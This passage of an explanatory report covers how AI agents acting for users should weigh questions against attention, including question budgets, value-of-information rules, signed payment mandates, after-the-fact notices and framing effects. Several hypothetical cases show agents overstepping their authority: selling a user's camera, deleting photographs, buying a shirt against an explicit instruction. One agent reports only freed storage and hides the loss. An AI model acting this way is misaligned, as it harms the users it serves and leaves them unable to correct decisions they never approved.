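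That number depends on the cost of notifying her. In one of Wang and colleagues' examples, a search costs 0.1, an answer costs 1, and so does each period of delay. If a notification costs 1.5 or less, the agent should ask at once. If it costs 3, the agent should ask after one failed search, and if it costs 8, after three failed searches. While waiting for her reply, the agent should keep searching until five attempts have failed, and withdraw the question if it finds the answer.

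It can make sense for an agent to ask more often if it can withdraw a question. In another example, the option to withdraw lowers the total cost slightly, from 3.60 to 3.55, but raises the chance that the person has to answer from 50% to 75%. Asking more often can also make sense when the agent has other useful work, because it loses less by waiting for a reply. A low number of questions is therefore a poor sign that an agent is using someone's attention well.

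When several agents have questions for a user, which one she should answer first depends on all of them. Suppose her travel agent has an urgent question whose answer is probably in her email, and her shopping agent has a less urgent one whose answer probably isn't. She should answer the travel question first. But if a third agent then needs something only she knows, it can be better to answer the shopping question first, because the travel agent will probably find its own answer and leave her free for the third. In simulations with three or four tasks, a policy that accounted for how answering one question delays the others came within 0.07% of the lowest possible penalty. Its penalty was on average 18% to 31% lower than that of simple rules such as always asking.

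The model's agents never act on a guess, so it leaves out the choice that matters most for trade-offs, which is whether to guess or ask. It also assumes that users always answer correctly, which is doubtful for someone clearing ten notifications between meetings.

### Limiting the number of questions

A simpler way to protect a user's attention is to cap the number of questions. Zhang, Rezaeian and colleagues (2026), in *Ask Less, Ask Better*, limited eight models to one, two or three questions per customer-service task. They also measured each question's burden as one unit for the interruption, plus up to one for being hard to read and up to one for not being worth asking. For example, a question that scores 0.75 out of 1 for readability and 0.4 for value has a burden of 1 + 0.25 + 0.6 = 1.85 units.

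With no limit on questions, the models asked an average of 2.84 per task and earned 49.4 out of 100 points for the results. The table shows how each limit changed these numbers.

| Budget | Fall in attention cost | Points lost | Share of the gain from asking that remained |
|---|---|---|---|
| One question | 73% | 7.1 | 49% |
| Two questions | 52% | 4.0 | 71% |
| Three questions | 36% | 2.8 | 80% |

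Limiting the models to one question gave up half of what questions added to the score. This loss looks small in the total score because the models earned much of that score without asking anything. Zhang and colleagues calculate that a limit is better for users who would give up more than about two points to avoid one unit of burden. Telling the models to ask sparingly was much less effective than a firm limit, reducing the burden by only 16%.

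Some models gained much more from each question than others. In telecom tasks, GPT-6-Astra asked 1.6 questions on average and gained 31.9 points from them, while GPT-4.1 asked 5.7 and gained 5.5 points. A question limit that suits one model may therefore be too tight or too loose for another.

Zhang and colleagues also tried a value-of-information rule, but it didn't reduce the burden and it lowered the score. REVOIR probably succeeded where this rule failed because it estimates how much an answer would improve the result, whereas their rule estimated how much a question would reveal about the user's needs. A question about someone's taste in hotel art, for example, could reveal a lot about them without helping the agent choose the right room. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues compared REVOIR with methods that aimed only to reduce uncertainty. With GPT-5.4-mini, when users couldn't correct an answer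 afterwards, those methods were about as accurate as REVOIR but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions.

A strict limit on questions is risky if it also covers questions about authority. An agent that has used its three questions on bed, floor and breakfast should still ask before selling the camera. Zhang and colleagues exempted confirmations that the company's rules required, and a personal agent would need a similar exemption for exchanges that only the user may approve.

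### When the agent doesn't know what to ask

The rule works only if the agent's confidence is accurate. Suppose an agent is 95% confident it will choose the right room but is right only 60% of the time. It calculates an expected loss of $2 and books without asking, but the true expected loss is $16. Each booking like this costs the user, on average, $11 more than asking would have.

Simulating the user doesn't fully solve this, because the same model may be wrong about both the user and its own uncertainty. If every wish REVOIR generates includes a preference for a four-star hotel, every simulated answer supports booking one, and asking appears worthless. This could happen simply because the model gives every simulated user its own default preference.

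The agent also has to notice that it is making a trade-off. An agent that treats old photographs as wasted space sees no loss in deleting them, so it has no loss to put into the formula. In one of Zhang and colleagues' shopping tests, agents with no limit on questions uncovered only 31.1% of shoppers' unstated requirements. Adding a review step usually removed poor questions, but it also blocked some good ones because it treated options on a product page as things the shopper wanted.

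*EComAgentBench* (Du, Li and Zhang, 2026) found a similar weakness in a test of seven models on 662 shopping tasks, with requirements spread across the request, a user profile and answers to questions. Some models asked the user a question in only 10% to 20% of tasks. Even an agent that asks often can fail to ask about what matters. GPT-5.4 asked in every task, but met 70.9% of the requirements it could learn only by asking, compared with 88.1% of those in the request.

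Fixed rules can make an agent ask about some trade-offs it would otherwise overlook. A user could require her agent to ask before it deletes personal files, sells belongings or shares her data, however confident it is. Users of the Electric Elves similarly reserved certain decisions for themselves. Such rules will lead to some unnecessary questions, but they also help where an agent is legally expected to find out a person's wishes, regardless of which option it calculates is best.

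### The price of the user's attention

The user's attention is also one of her interests, so an agent that asks a question trades some of it for a better result elsewhere, usually without her approval. When it should ask depends heavily on how much she minds being interrupted. Suppose choosing the wrong room would cost her $40. If she would pay $1 to avoid an interruption, the agent should ask whenever it is less than 97.5% confident in its choice, but if she would pay $20, it should ask only when it is less than 50% confident. The same user might pay $1 on a slow train and $20 in the middle of an exam.

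The agent has to estimate what the user's attention is worth, because asking her each time would itself interrupt her. It could ask once, when she sets it up, whether she would rather check small choices or live with a few mistakes. It could then adjust to how she responds and save minor questions for when she is free. Her initial preference will still be wrong on some days, but misjudging the value of her attention by a few dollars matters little when the trade-off involves a camera or her savings. The agent should estimate that value most carefully when a question would save her only slightly more than the attention it takes is worth.

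### Approval by habit

All these calculations hold only if the user reads the question. People who receive many requests may start to approve them without reading, as Donna Ping did when she signed the nursing home's stack of papers. A user who has approved forty harmless calendar changes has little reason to read the forty-first closely, even if it moves her exercise to dawn.

Suppose an agent asks a user to approve 100 exchanges, and she would refuse five of them if she read the requests. Each of those five would cost her $40. If she reads every request, she avoids $200 in losses. If she reads one in five and approves the rest unread, she avoids $40 on average, and about four of the bad exchanges go ahead with her apparent consent. If the agent instead asks only about the 20 exchanges it is least sure of, which include four of the five bad ones, and she reads them all, she avoids $160 in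 losses with a fifth of the interruptions. This depends on the agent being able to identify the exchanges it is unsure about, and on the user reading a larger share of the requests when there are fewer of them.

There is some evidence that pointless questions are especially tiring. When Zhang and colleagues had two annotators compare pairs of conversations with the same number of questions, the annotators usually found the one whose questions were less worthwhile more tiring. The length of the questions hardly mattered. But the annotators were reading other people's conversations with simulated users, so their judgments don't show how carefully anyone reads requests about their own money.

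An agent can stop asking because a user approves its requests out of habit. If she approves the more expensive hotel room 20 times without looking, the agent's confidence that she wants it could rise from 60% to 95%, and it would then calculate that it no longer needs to ask.

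## How an agent can show the user what it gave up

An agent that books the $281 room without asking can still tell the conference-goer that another room cost $148. It can also agree on some trade-offs with her before it starts searching, and show her others as it finds them.

### Rules written before the task

A mandate is a recorded statement of what a user has authorised an agent to do, with its limits. In practice, most permissions for agents cover price, timing and product details. Shlomit Wagman, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School and the founder of Integria AI, thinks this is too little. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, proposes that mandates also state the user's priorities, the trade-offs she accepts and rejects, and when the agent must check back, as in "nothing nonrefundable without asking me." The conference-goer's mandate might be:

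- Three stars or more in midtown, for less than $300 a night.
- I'd pay up to $60 a night more for a fourth star and up to $30 for a better location.
- Don't save money by putting me more than 20 minutes' walk from the venue.
- Ask me before you book anything nonrefundable.

These rules nearly settle the choice between the two hotels. The star and the location are worth at most $90 to her, so the extra 0.2 rating points would have to be worth at least $43, or $215 a point, to justify the more expensive room. Travellers' bookings suggest few people would pay that much, so the agent should book the cheaper room if it is refundable and close enough to the venue.

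A user can write rules for these trades only if she knows how much of one interest she would give up for another, and many people don't know what a fourth hotel star is worth to them until they see the price. Her instructions to the agent can allow for this with a rule such as "ask me about any difference over $50 that I haven't covered". They should also include a date and the reason for each rule, so that the agent can tell when a rule may no longer apply.

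### How the Agent Payments Protocol works

Google's Agent Payments Protocol (AP2) turns mandates into records that shops and payment companies can check. According to PYMNTS's *Google Unveils a Payment Protocol for AI-Driven Commerce*, more than 60 firms supported its launch, including American Express, Mastercard and PayPal. The first version used separate mandates for the user's request, the final basket and the payment. AP2's newer *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)* has a Checkout Mandate for what the agent buys and a Payment Mandate for how it pays. Both carry digital signatures, which show who approved them and whether anyone has altered them since.

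If the user is present, she sees the finished purchase and approves it directly. If she is away, the process works like this:

1. The agent turns her request into limits and drafts "open" mandates that contain them.
2. A trusted screen shows her the limits and asks for her approval. This screen must run on ordinary code, not a language model. The open mandates also include a key that ties them to her agent, and they should expire as soon as the task allows.
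3. The agent chooses a room, and the hotel sends it a signed checkout with the details.
4. The agent writes "closed" mandates for this particular purchase, signs them with its own key and sends them with the open ones.
5. The company that supplies the card details checks the payment against her limits, and the hotel checks the booking.
6. If every check succeeds, the payment goes through and the companies issue signed receipts. The agent can't present open mandates again unless it has received a rejection.

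In a dispute, the mandates and receipts together are evidence of what the user and each company saw. They could show that the conference-goer approved a midtown hotel for less than $300 and that the hotel charged her $281.

AP2's checks can't show that the agent chose well. One question on AP2's website is how a merchant can be sure that an agent's request reflects what the user really wants and isn't the result of an AI error. But the specification leaves open how the agent works out what the user wants. If the agent misunderstands her in the first step and she approves the limits without noticing, every later check can still succeed.

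The checks also cover only one purchase at a time. Developers can add new kinds of limits if they define how a program should test them, so "refundable rooms only" is fairly easy to enforce. "Up to $60 more for a fourth star" is harder because the Times Square hotel doesn't know what the agent would have paid elsewhere. An agent could save its search results so the user or an arbitrator could compare the options later, but the protocol doesn't require this.

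Detailed mandates could also weaken the user's bargaining position. A hotel that learns she would pay $60 more for a fourth star has a reason to charge $60 more. AP2 requires agents to reveal only the limits a company needs for its checks, but a company that must check a price limit will still see it.

Records from different companies may not fit together either. In an example from Fortune's *Google can track exactly how your agent spends your money* (2026), a user tells an agent to find a shirt for less than $30 but not buy it, and the agent orders one anyway. The retailer has a record of the order, the agent's provider has a record of the instruction, and the payment service has a record of the charge. Each record may be accurate, but nothing links the charge to the task. The article suggests that the provider should keep the original request, turn it into limits that other companies can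 enforce, and have the user approve those limits before the agent starts. A bill that Senator Mark Warner introduced in July 2026 would generally require agents that act for users to keep real-time records, but wouldn't expressly require a chain of evidence across companies.

Such a chain would settle the dispute about the shirt, because the agent disobeyed a clear instruction, but it would help much less with the hotel, where the user authorised the errand and the dispute is over whether the better room was worth $133 to her.

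### Permission to spend and permission to judge

On 13 November 2026, OpenAI launched ChatGPT Wallet for ChatGPT Pro subscribers in the United States. According to OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026), agents can pay without accessing the user's card details, and every purchase requires a security check. *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases* (Steele, 2026) reports that the user reviews the items and total, picks a card and approves the purchase, for example with a face or fingerprint scan. OpenAI expects to give agents more control over time.

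This approval step protects users from purchases they never saw. It does less to reveal trade-offs, because a user who approves the $281 room knows its price but learns about the $148 room only if the agent mentions it.

Wagman thinks that requiring approval for every purchase won't last and shouldn't, because an agent that needs it only speeds up checkout. She worries about what agents will do without it. She imagines an agent that plans a family holiday on a $5,000 budget. It books nonrefundable flights for the wrong weekend and a hotel 40 minutes from the beach, and accepts a counteroffer from the airline's agent that drops the checked bags. The family authorised every payment, and every merchant delivered what the agent ordered, but Wagman argues that permission to spend doesn't include permission to make such judgments.

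Her example combines different failures. The wrong weekend is an error, since no family would want it. The distant hotel may be a trade-off, if it was cheaper and the agent thought the saving was worth the travel. A mandate that set a maximum distance from the beach would have ruled out the hotel, but the family would have had to think of that limit in advance. Otherwise, they depend on the agent to tell them about the trade-off while they can still change it.

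### Presenting the exchange during the task

Before showing a user her options, an agent should remove any option if another is at least as good in every respect and better in at least one. It should then describe what she would gain and lose in terms she uses herself. For a four-night hotel stay, it could offer her "$532 more in total for a fourth star, a rating of 8.2 instead of 8.0, and Times Square instead of Hell's Kitchen". A calendar agent should say "exercise at 6 a.m. on Thursday" rather than "one event rescheduled", which leaves out the early start.

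Sometimes no option meets all the user's requirements, and the agent has to ask her which one to relax. Meflah, Brabra and Gaaloul (2026), in *A Negotiation-Aware Hybrid LLM Framework for Intent Interpretation and Service Discovery*, built a system that does this for people ordering cloud computing services. A language model looks for requirements that conflict with each other, and ordinary code checks the rest against the providers' catalogues. For each conflict, a language model proposes one or more changes that would make the request possible, keeping them as small as it can. The user sees all the proposals at once and picks one per conflict. The system then updates the request and checks it again, because a change can create a new conflict.

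In one example, a user wants a type of local network connection between two components in different regions, which no cloud provider can supply. The system might suggest a different type of connection or putting both components in the same region. In tests on 70 requests, it was better at detecting conflicts and finding suitable services than simpler ways of prompting a model.

A travel agent could use the same approach for someone who wants four stars, a Times Square address, free cancellation and a price below $200. It might offer her these choices:

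- pay $229 a night;
- accept three stars;
- stay 15 minutes' walk away;
- give up free cancellation.

The rule that changes should be as small as possible is harder to apply here. Paying $29 more could be a smaller or larger change than losing free cancellation, depending on how likely she is to cancel and how much she minds losing the money. If the agent offers only the change it considers smallest, it makes the trade-off for her before she sees the list. The agent can avoid this by offering at least one way to relax each requirement, as long as the list stays short.

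### How much users want to see and approve

Some users want to confirm every action, and others want to hear nothing until the task is done. *PrefIx* (Li, Chen and colleagues, 2026) describes 31 such preferences about how an agent behaves while it works. A user may want to confirm each action, each group of related actions, or none. She may also want a compact answer or a summary with details on request.

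Researchers tested whether agents could adapt to users' unstated preferences. GPT-4.1 played users with one preference each, and four other models acted as the agents. With general instructions and no conversation history, the agents averaged 3.28 on a five-point scale for matching the user's preference. The average rose to 3.88 when they saw an earlier conversation with hints about what the user liked and were instructed to work out her preferences. The gain ranged from 4% for Kimi K2 to 32% for Gemini 3 Flash.

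Some of this improvement may come from the different instructions rather than the history. Language models also did the scoring, although their ratings agreed reasonably well with those of five volunteers on a small sample. Because the users were simulated, the results don't show how many real people prefer each style, but they suggest that an agent could learn from past conversations whether someone wants one confirmation for a whole trip or one for each booking.

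*What to Delegate, What to Preserve* (Wheeler, Rammouz and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 289 American adults with experience of AI. Each person considered nine everyday tasks from a set of 45 and chose how much of each an AI should do, from none (0) to all of it (4). The table shows four of the survey's nine areas of life.

| Area | Average | Wanted AI to do all of it | Wanted AI to do none of it |
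|---|---|---|---|
| Travel | 2.40 | 21.1% | 10.4% |
| Communication | 2.37 | 25.3% | not given |
| Personal finance | 2.07 | 17.0% | 18.7% |
| Mental health and emotional support | 1.51 | 10.0% | 31.8% |

People wanted the AI to do more if they trusted it more, expected it to save them money, or had already used AI for the task. They wanted it to do less if they worried that their lives would become less fulfilling. Privacy concerns made no clear difference once the researchers accounted for these factors.

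Many written answers described an agent that does most of the work but leaves important decisions to the user. One person wanted the agent to act alone but wanted to "approve and review major changes" personally. Another wanted a subscription agent to cancel a service and show proof of the cancellation.

Only 8.8% of the survey's usable answers explicitly asked for review, approval or a final say, and 3.3% asked for sources, reasons or proof. People may not mention oversight they take for granted, and they were imagining agents rather than using them. Still, these results give little support for showing every user every choice the agent makes.

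### Notices after the agent has acted

An agent that has made an exchange on its own can send a short notice with the loss, the assumption behind the exchange and a way to reverse it. For the hotel, it could write:

> I booked a four-star hotel by Times Square, rated 8.2, for $281 a night. A three-star hotel in Hell's Kitchen, rated 8.0, was $133 a night cheaper. I assumed the extra star and the location are worth the difference to you. You can switch at no charge until 6 p.m. on Thursday if the cheaper room is still available.

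The user can compare the rate in this assumption with her own and correct it if she disagrees, which she couldn't do if the agent had written only "Chosen to match your preferences."

For the supplier call, the notice could be:

> The supplier call is on Wednesday at 6 p.m., during your exercise hour. I moved your exercise to 6 a.m. on Thursday, so you may get less sleep. I assumed the call can't wait until next week. You can tap to restore your exercise hour and offer the supplier Monday instead.

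Here the agent has to offer a complete alternative. If the button only restored the exercise hour, the user would still have to find another time for the call.

The camera needs more care:

> I sold the film camera from your shelf for $400. I assumed you no longer want it because you haven't used it for six years. The buyer will collect it on Saturday and has agreed that you can cancel until then. You can tap to cancel and refund the buyer.

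If the camera belonged to her late father, this notice shows her the mistake in time to reverse the sale, but only because the agent arranged with the buyer to delay the handover. An agent can check for this problem by drafting the notice before it acts. If it can't tell the user how to reverse the sale, and the loss might matter to her, it should ask her before selling.

An agent also can't notify the user of a loss it never recognised. For example, after deleting old photographs, it might report only that it had freed 12 gigabytes.

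### How showing can mislead

An accurate description can still steer a user towards one option. In a 1981 experiment, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people to choose between two responses to a disease that threatened 600 lives. When they described the results as lives saved, 72% chose the safe response, compared with 22% when they described the same results as deaths. An agent could likewise describe the same choice to the conference-goer as "a better-reviewed room for $133 more" or "nearly the same rating for $133 less", and both would be true. Giving her the ratings, 8.2 and 8.0, leaves less room for the wording to steer her.

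The order of the options matters too. In *The Power of Rankings* (2018), Raluca Ursu studied hotel searches on Expedia where the site listed hotels in random order. A hotel's position affected whether people looked at it, but not whether they bought it once they had looked. This suggests that order does less harm in a list of two or three that the user reads in full than in a list of 40.

Extra options can also distort a choice. In 1982, Joel Huber, John Payne and Christopher Puto found that people chose an option more often when a clearly worse one was added. If an agent added a worse four-star hotel by Times Square, at $295 with a rating of 8.0, the $281 room would look like a bargain. Later researchers often failed to find this effect with pictures or verbal descriptions, but agents usually compare hotels by numbers. Removing clearly worse options therefore saves the user's attention and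 avoids a possible bias.

Explanations can make people trust an AI too much. Wheeler and colleagues cite earlier research in which explanations led people to rely more on AI recommendations without making the decisions they reached with the AI more accurate, especially when the AI was wrong. A well-worded reason for booking the $281 room might persuade a user who would have objected if shown only the prices.

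Helping to build an agent may have a similar effect. In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) had 12 people in Britain help create agents to represent their views on home energy. Each person filled in a survey, and GPT-5 used the answers to write a description of that person. In an interview, they corrected the description and compared their own answers to three test questions with the agent's. If the answers differed too much, a program updated the description and the agent tried again.

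Ten of the 12 participants strongly agreed that their agent represented them well. Fell then compared the agents' answers with the participants' own on new questions, and the results ranged from nearly complete disagreement on direction to full agreement. The agents gave strong answers more often than the participants did, and never chose "neither", although participants sometimes did. Whenever an agent and its participant disagreed about slowing electric car charging, the agent supported the idea and the participant opposed it.

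This may be partly because participants had mostly seen the answers they had helped to correct. Some also moved towards their agent's view. One man had opposed automatic control of his appliances, but after reading the agent's answer he decided that his real objection was to control by other companies. The agent may have helped him understand his own view or given him a new one. Fell can't fully tell these possibilities apart, because most participants had no settled opinions on the subject. The sample is also too small to show how common the problem is.

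Sim, Foong and colleagues (2026) report a more encouraging figure in *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling*. Fifteen people trained an agent to make decisions about resuscitation for them, and they agreed with it 86.7% of the time. But the researchers measured this agreement in the same workshops where people trained the agent, and they warn that users may expect too much of such agents.

A user who has written a detailed mandate and approved a few well-worded notices could become overconfident in the same way. The agent can test itself by recording a prediction of each new choice before she makes it, then showing her how often it was right. If it correctly predicted only six of her last ten hotel bookings, that record gives her a better reason to keep checking its work than an explanation would.

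### Whether disclosure defeats the purpose of delegating

People delegate partly to avoid thinking about the details. If the agent tells the user about every option it passed over, she may save little effort by delegating, and she might miss the important notices among the trivial ones.

One answer is to rank notices by what is at stake. As in the earlier formula for reversible exchanges, *p* is the chance that the user would have refused, *L* her loss, *r* the chance that she undoes the exchange in time and *c* the cost of doing so. If she would never have found out without a notice, the notice saves her an average of

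*p* × *r* × (*L* − *c*)

Here are some illustrative figures:

| Exchange | *p* | *L* | *r* | *c* | Loss at stake (*p* × *L*) | Saved by a notice |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| More expensive hotel | 40% | $100 | 90% | $5 | $40 | $34.20 |
| Exercise moved to dawn | 30% | $20 | 90% | $1 | $6 | $5.13 |
| Lower floor in the hotel | 30% | $3 | 90% | $1 | $0.90 | $0.54 |
| Camera, after the buyer has taken it | 20% | $1,000 | 0% | – | $200 | $0 |

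If reading a notice takes $1 worth of the user's attention, the agent should tell her about the hotel and the exercise hour right away and record the floor in a log she can open if she likes. This matches the preference for a summary with details on request.

The last row shows why the agent shouldn't rank notices only by what the user can still undo. Under that ranking, the agent would never have to tell her that it sold the camera, whereas ranking by the loss at stake would put the camera first. She has a strong claim to know what happened to her belongings, and once she knows, she could try to buy the camera back, complain, or stop the agent from selling anything else of her father's.

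The ranking still depends on the agent's own estimates. An agent that assumes nobody cares about old photographs will put their deletion at the bottom of the log. As with questions, the user can guard against this by setting fixed rules about what the agent must always report. The agent could also show her one randomly chosen low-ranked exchange each week. If she often objects to these, its estimates are wrong and it should report more.

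Small exchanges can also add up. If an agent pays $4 for faster delivery 30 times in a month, no single purchase deserves a notice, but together they cost the user $120. A monthly total would show her how much the agent spends on faster delivery and let her decide whether it should continue.
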